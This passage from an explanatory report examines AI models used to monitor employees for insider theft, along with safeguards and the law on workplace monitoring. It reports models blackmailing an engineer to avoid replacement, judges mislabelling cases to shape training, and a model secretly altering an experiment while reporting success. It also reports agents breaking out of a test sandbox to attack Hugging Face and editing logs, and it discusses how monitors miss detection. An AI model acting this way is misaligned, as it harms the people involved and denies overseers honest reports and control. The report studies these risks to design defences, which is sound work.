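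| Forges an email | Writing to mailboxes or email records | No |
| Gets an honest employee fired | Power to punish, or managers who accept its word without checking | No |

The objection is therefore strongest against the more ambitious parts of Shlegeris's proposal. An AI that manages permissions must be able to change them, and an AI administrator must be able to alter systems. A monitor needs only the first power in the table. If the company keeps its other controls, a monitor that ignores a theft leaves it about as safe as it was without a monitor. The loss is much greater if the company dismissed its analysts or stopped asking for second approvals because it had a monitor.

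An insider who writes the monitor's instructions may not need a clever message, because they could simply add a line telling it to ignore one account. A company can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve every change to the instructions, as it would for any other sensitive action.

### Models that blackmailed an engineer

The commenter's story begins with an attacker, but a model might also act against a company with no attacker involved. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own to reach a goal or avoid replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main test. The model worked at a fictional company and could read its internal email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind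 the decision was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models, including OpenAI's o3 at 9%, did so much less often in adapted versions of the test, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved him.

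These rates are very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company. Anthropic deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, whereas at a real company a model that objected to being replaced could tell someone. Anthropic also called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived" and, as The Decoder noted, had tailored the scenarios to its own models.

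Still, a monitor that reads employees' email would have the same kind of information as the models in the test. It would also need a way to deliver a threat, and could use its alarms if they contain free text. One of Shlegeris's commenters, discussing AI auditors that two rivals might agree to install in each other's facilities, suggested letting the auditor report only that all is well or that something is wrong. This would rule out blackmail, but a security analyst told only that something is wrong would have to redo the investigation. A company could compromise by letting the monitor attach original log entries and choose a reason from a fixed list.

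### How newer models behave

Newer Claude models do far better on the blackmail test. Anthropic says every one since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its evaluation of agentic misalignment (heise, *Anthropic finds answer*). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the original problem largely to gaps in safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out tasks.

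In three tests, a model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues warned that training a model on situations close to a test can hide misalignment without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Training on examples in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked better. It produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader set of tests. An employer choosing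 a monitor should therefore give little weight to a perfect score on a well-known test and try the model in situations from its own offices.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new kinds of failure in recent models, one of which bears directly on monitoring. The researchers asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction for moral reasons, for example because following it would have helped a government spy on its citizens. The judge only had to report whether the AI had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers told the judge that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse.

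Five Claude models gave the wrong answer 62% to 86% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged the refusal and then gave the consequences as a reason to deny it. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that a "yes" would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong answers fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were the same, so the change in consequences caused the drop.

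Four models from other companies were wrong only 1% to 14% of the time. This doesn't show that they are more reliable judges in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about. Other models may have biases that this test didn't measure.

Suppose an engineer copies files showing that his employer helps a government track dissidents. A monitor that expects an alarm to get him fired might label the copying as routine. Lynch and colleagues tested judgements about AI models, not about employees, so the size of this risk is unknown. Their results do suggest some precautions. A stricter definition of following an instruction cut Claude Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 86% to 7%, although the model often gave no usable answer instead. A monitor should likewise be asked a narrow question, such as whether an account sent files outside the company,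 rather than whether the employee did wrong. Leaving out the consequences helped too, but Mythos Preview was still wrong 28% of the time. An option to decline would let the monitor pass a case to a person, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had that option in one version of the test and still gave the wrong label 27% of the time.

Lynch and colleagues also gave models the power to change files. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly altered it and reported that it had run successfully. It did something similar in 11 of 20 runs, while 11 other models did so only once in 220 runs combined. In another simulation, a company founder wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified the company's records for him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would make models fail, so rates in ordinary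 use are probably much lower. But these results make the commenter's steps about altered evidence more believable for any AI that has permission to alter it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked and damaged another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

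Between 11 and 13 July the agents took control of parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be used the way the test required. They looked for ways to cheat, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined largely because it might help the other agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune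 (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's own chronology shows that it came close to stopping the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a test but decide they need not stop it |
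| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken over an internal service, which OpenAI shuts down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp in early July how much the agents' messages mattered. A better monitor would not have fixed this, because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July had already reached people who could have stopped the tests. Google made a similar mistake after its alarm about Ding.

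The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, all small and obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents changed some logs within their reach. But the investigators never saw them change the source of the transcripts. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

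METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### An AI that read the evidence

METR's investigation also tested the use of AI to read logs. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

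GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For instance, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had the model review the case again, it suggested the behaviour might be less worrying because other agents had approved the change.

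The researchers caught no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, though no team could have read so much material in six days without AI. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, but METR said any important removals were noted in the report.

A monitor may therefore be too lenient with a suspect even if it isn't scheming. If reading a long account of what an agent was doing biases the monitor in the agent's favour, reading an engineer's notes and messages for months might have the same effect.

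The attack itself is weaker evidence about monitors, because OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and had switched off safeguards that its public products use. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that a model assigned to guard a company would attack it instead. But the agents used methods that their instructions forbade, so a company shouldn't rely on instructions alone to keep a monitor from going beyond its job.

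A company could also give its monitor targets it can't meet together, such as catching every theft and raising no more than ten false alarms a day. The monitor may then try to make its results seem better, for example by closing alarms it hasn't investigated. Managers can make this less likely by letting the monitor report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, without counting that as a failure.

### Limiting the monitor's powers

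A commenter on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* noted that security staff in large companies may have only read access, while a separate team makes all changes. The same arrangement would suit a monitoring AI, which could read the logs and report what it found while other people or simple software suspended accounts.

Read-only access removes most of the powers in the earlier table, but a monitor that can read everyone's email and every system log still has information that would be very useful to a spy. So it should have no internet connection and should send its reports only to a fixed destination inside the company.

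A monitor that checks commands before they run must also be able to block them, so an attacker who controlled it could block the investigators' commands. An emergency route around the monitor, like Google's offline keys, would prevent this. A company could require two people to use that route together.

Taking away the AI's power to dismiss alarms is much harder. The hypothetical company with a million commands gets about 10,000 false alarms a day, and something has to close nearly all of them. The company can still keep every closed alarm on record and send all alarms about its most valuable systems to a person.

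People could also reread a sample of the closed alarms, but this gives only modest protection. If a subverted monitor closed ten alarms about one theft along with 10,000 others, someone who reread 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. A second AI could reread them all. At the prices in Bergman's test, rechecking 10,000 commands would cost between about $6 and $129 a day, though fully investigating each one would cost more.

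Logs that the monitor can't alter are the best supported of these safeguards. The agents at OpenAI edited the copies they could reach, but investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened because the original records were elsewhere. But the logs have to stay protected even if the AI breaks into other systems. Agents got further into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, and METR couldn't rule out that they altered records then. A company should also keep the monitor's own decisions in the protected logs, so that people can later see which thefts it ignored.

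The second AI should come from a different supplier. In the judging test by Lynch and colleagues, the Claude models shared a bias that models from other companies mostly lacked, so a second Claude model would often have confirmed the first one's wrong answer. Copies of one model may also help each other, as the agents at OpenAI did. A commenter on the same post about insiders said that an accountant and an electrician would find it much easier to agree on a plan to rob their employer if they shared a brain. However, models from different suppliers could still make the same mistakes.

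A second supplier also helps when the first one's model is unavailable. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, AI providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers. This is a mild version of the commenter's fear that security AI would treat investigators as enemies. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 events. It ran the model on its own computers, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left its systems.

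As another commenter pointed out, a company with 100 developers can fire the one who misbehaves and keep the other 99. If it uses 100 copies of one AI model and discovers that the model is untrustworthy, it has the same problem with all of them, which is another reason to have a replacement ready.

Shlegeris's main precaution against an untrustworthy model was the sting operation. If a monitor ignored one attack in 20, a company that planted 60 fake attacks would have about a 95% chance of catching the monitor at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). This works only if the monitor can't tell the fakes from real attacks. In 12 of its 20 runs of the experiment it sabotaged, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. A monitor that ignored only one person's account would pass every test that used other accounts.

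An employee accused by the monitor needs someone who can check the case without relying on the monitor. In the story of the forged email, a person with access to the mail server's records could find that the message never left her account. That person would need time to read the records and the authority to overrule the alarm. Employees who suspect the monitor also need a way to report it that it can't block, even if this only means walking to a colleague's office. Appeals can correct false accusations, but they won't reveal a theft the monitor ignored, because no one has been accused and so no one will appeal.

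## What does AI monitoring do to employees, and what does the law allow?

A monitoring AI reads every employee's work, including that of the many people who never set off an alarm, so it can affect more people than those it falsely accuses. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, but mostly in cases where employers wanted to know how hard people were working. Their results therefore apply only partly to an employer looking for thieves.

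### What studies of monitored workers find

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 separate groups of people. The table shows the correlation between monitoring and four outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Groups | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
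|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored 100 of its 200 employees, a correlation of −0.10 between monitoring and job satisfaction would mean that the less satisfied half of the workforce included about 55 monitored employees and 45 unmonitored ones. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratory studies, probably because a short task can't reproduce years of being watched.

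Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules on purpose, for example by working slowly, wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues. It matters most for security, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Nearly all of that evidence comes from workplaces rather than controlled experiments, and employers with more misconduct may be more likely to install monitoring.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, EQ Consultants' repost of an article by the researchers, describes an experiment that tested whether monitoring causes rule-breaking. The researchers told half of 200 American employees that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reports the researchers' explanation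 that watched people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave that responsibility to whoever is watching. Mellor doesn't say how large the difference was. Cheating on a small task is also very different from stealing model weights, which can lead to prison.

Fewer studies have measured trust. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that employees had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

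The monitoring in these studies does not closely resemble an AI that reads logs for signs of theft. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the workplace research took place in call centres, where work is highly standardised. Security monitoring may bother people less, because the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and about zero when it did not, and a security monitor gives most employees no feedback on their work. But reading someone's messages is more intrusive than counting their calls, and an alarm about theft is more threatening than a poor appraisal.

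### How monitoring can weaken security

Employees who dislike monitoring can move their activity to places it doesn't cover. Siegel and colleagues note that monitoring became less useful for stopping private web browsing at work once people had smartphones and no longer needed the company's computers for it. An engineer who discusses a project on a personal phone to avoid the monitor may mean no harm, but this puts company information on a device the company can't protect and makes the company's logs less complete.

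Security teams also depend on people reporting their own mistakes. If a clerk types her password into a fake login page and phones the security team at once, the team can lock her account before the thief uses it. But she may say nothing if she expects the mistake to count against her.

Monitoring may drive skilled staff to leave or deter them from joining. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites research in which job candidates were less willing to accept an offer from a company with heavy monitoring, and thought the company less ethical even when it gave the usual justifications for monitoring. The same review links monitoring to higher staff turnover, though perhaps only indirectly. For a security team, losing one administrator who knows which odd-looking transfers are routine could matter more than a slight fall in average satisfaction. Departures are also a security risk, because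 an employee who is about to leave, like Ding, still has access and may want to take something with them.

These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether their effects outweigh the thefts that monitoring prevents. A company can reduce these effects fairly cheaply. It can keep the security monitor's results away from the managers who decide on pay and promotion, and it can explain what the monitor reads and why. In one study that Mellor mentions, explaining monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. The explanation needn't include the monitor's instructions, which an insider could use to practise evading it. Telling employees about the organisation's values may also help. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found evidence that this reduced misconduct in an experiment with gig workers.

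### The case for an AI reader

Monitoring protects people as well as companies. A hospital clerk who looks up a former partner's medical records harms a patient, and the patient cannot watch the clerk. Monitoring also protects colleagues. In the example of Reyes and Cole, good logs would clear Cole after someone else used his account.

An AI may also protect privacy better than human investigators do. Suppose an analyst has to read 400 of an employee's emails to find out whether one transfer was legitimate. She will also learn about his divorce and his blood tests, and she may know him personally. An AI could read the same emails and show her only the two that mention the transfer.

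Paying analysts to read everyone's email costs too much, and that has protected employees' privacy. Once AI makes reading cheap, the company may read 400 emails from every employee instead of 400 from one suspect. Fewer people would see each private message, but a machine would process far more of them. Whether employees gain depends on whether the AI replaces searches by people or adds searches that would never have happened, and on where the text goes. A company that sends its logs to an outside AI provider discloses them to another organisation. A promise that only the AI reads the messages gives employees little protection if any manager can ask it what an employee has been complaining about.

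### False accusations and whistleblowers

At a large company, most alarms would concern innocent people. Someone who works at night because of a sick child, travels often or has just changed teams would set off alarms more often than a colleague with regular habits. Even a quickly closed investigation can harm an employee if their manager hears of it. The company should therefore check the records before anyone tells the manager, and let the employee respond to the evidence before it decides anything. Once it has cleared someone, it should also delete the record of the suspicion, because several harmless alarms may later look like a pattern.

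Whistleblowers raise a harder problem, because the monitor may correctly detect what they did. An employee who finds that her company is hiding a safety defect may open files outside her usual work, copy them late at night and contact a lawyer or journalist. A thief's records could look the same. The simulated employee who visited WikiLeaks and set off DMFI's alarm could just as well have been a whistleblower. A tool for tracing leaks to the press, like the one OpenAI reportedly uses, is even more likely to identify whistleblowers.

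The law protects some employees who report wrongdoing. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 bans retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law through the proper channels, and requires those who receive a report to keep the reporting person's identity confidential. It also generally protects people who report from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

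Neither law stops a monitor from identifying the whistleblower before anyone considers whether the law protects her. A company can stop the monitor from reading its reporting channel and employees' communications with regulators and lawyers. A thief could send stolen data through these unread channels, so the company might still record the size of each transfer without reading its contents. If an alarm appears to concern a report of wrongdoing, someone outside her management chain should decide how to respond, since her managers may be the people she is reporting.

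### Reading employees' messages in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows employers to process personal data only on certain legal grounds. Security teams usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires the employer to weigh its own needs against the employee's rights. Under the regulation's preamble, network security counts as such an interest, but only to the extent that the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Consent is rarely a safe alternative, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer.

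The GDPR also generally bars employers from reusing logs collected for security to rank people's productivity. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the employer must assess its effects beforehand. With narrow exceptions, people also have the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer may therefore still break the rule if a manager simply approves every dismissal the monitoring system recommends.

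Countries can add stricter rules for workplaces. In Germany, for instance, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that monitors behaviour or performance.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies the right to respect for private life and correspondence. Its main ruling on employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had read an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for personal use of its systems. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right, and listed what national courts should consider in such cases.

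| What courts should ask | How it applies to a monitoring AI |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice in advance? | Employees should know that an AI may read the content of messages, not only that the company keeps logs |
| How far did the monitoring go, and how many people saw the results? | Reading content is more intrusive than recording who wrote to whom |
| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | Reading content needs a weightier reason |
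| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | The AI could check the size and destination of transfers first |
| What were the consequences for the employee? | Dismissal is harder to justify than a warning |
| Were there adequate safeguards? | The system could keep messages closed to people until there is an alarm |

Secret monitoring is harder to justify, but not always unlawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket with large unexplained losses hid cameras over its tills for ten days and dismissed the employees it filmed stealing. The court accepted this because the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, but said that the slightest suspicion would not be enough. Using AI to secretly read every employee's messages all year would be much harder to defend, since the employer would start without suspecting anyone. Neither ruling concerned AI, so it isn't settled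 how much less intrusive it is for a machine to read messages than for a person to read them.

### Is security monitoring high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include those intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work. This category has no exception for security. It also covers freelancers and other self-employed people, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, so it includes contractors, as does CISA's definition of an insider.

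The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify which AI systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the main test is generally the system's intended purpose, which the supplier's instructions and advertising help to establish. The draft leaves some room for monitoring that other laws require, such as logging transactions under rules against market abuse, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. A company that chose to monitor its engineers for theft couldn't easily rely on this.

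Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk label if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's reliability or behaviour, and Faegre Drinker (2026) specifically mentioned monitoring tools that use behavioural scores.

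A system that scores each employee's day for signs of theft is therefore probably high-risk. A company has a better argument that it is evaluating commands and not people if it uses a shell that judges one command at a time, with no memory of who typed the earlier ones. That argument weakens if the company collects the blocked commands under each engineer's name and uses them in disciplinary cases.

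High-risk systems are legal, but they come with many duties. The provider, usually the developer, has to manage the system's risks, document it, assess whether it meets the rules and register it. The employer has to assign competent people to oversee it and tell employees about it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an employer can also become the provider by using a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. A security team that gives a chatbot the logs and asks it to rank employees by how suspicious they look might take on all of these duties without realising it.

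These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include workplace monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines won't be binding even when they are final, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### California's limits on dismissal by AI

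California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, restricts what employers can do after an alarm. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use a result that the person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

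The bill's full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement and that materially affects people. It excludes firewalls, antivirus software and tools for managing identity and access. A company might argue that an AI that only blocks commands is an access tool, but that argument would be much harder to make for an AI that names a suspected thief.

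An employer that relies mainly on the AI to dismiss an employee must give them a written notice that states this and names a person to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The law also forbids employers to use such systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it, which could protect some whistleblowers.

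The protection has gaps. The reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that the AI used. If an attacker uploaded the archive from Cole's stolen account, the logs would support the AI's mistaken conclusion, and the reviewer would miss the mistake unless they also looked for evidence such as the phone call or the unfamiliar computer. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily". However, once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is trivial for a large company, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

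SB 947 does not require employers to tell employees in advance that an AI is assessing them. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have required such notice in most cases and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal rules or contracts for national security and defence work, where insider-threat programmes are common.

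From 1 January 2027, a second new law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states, with an exception for safety. This could affect monitoring tools that search messages for signs of a disgruntled employee, but CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the ban as applying to predictions from biometric data, such as measurements of the face or body. On that reading, an employer could still use AI to look for anger in employees' emails.
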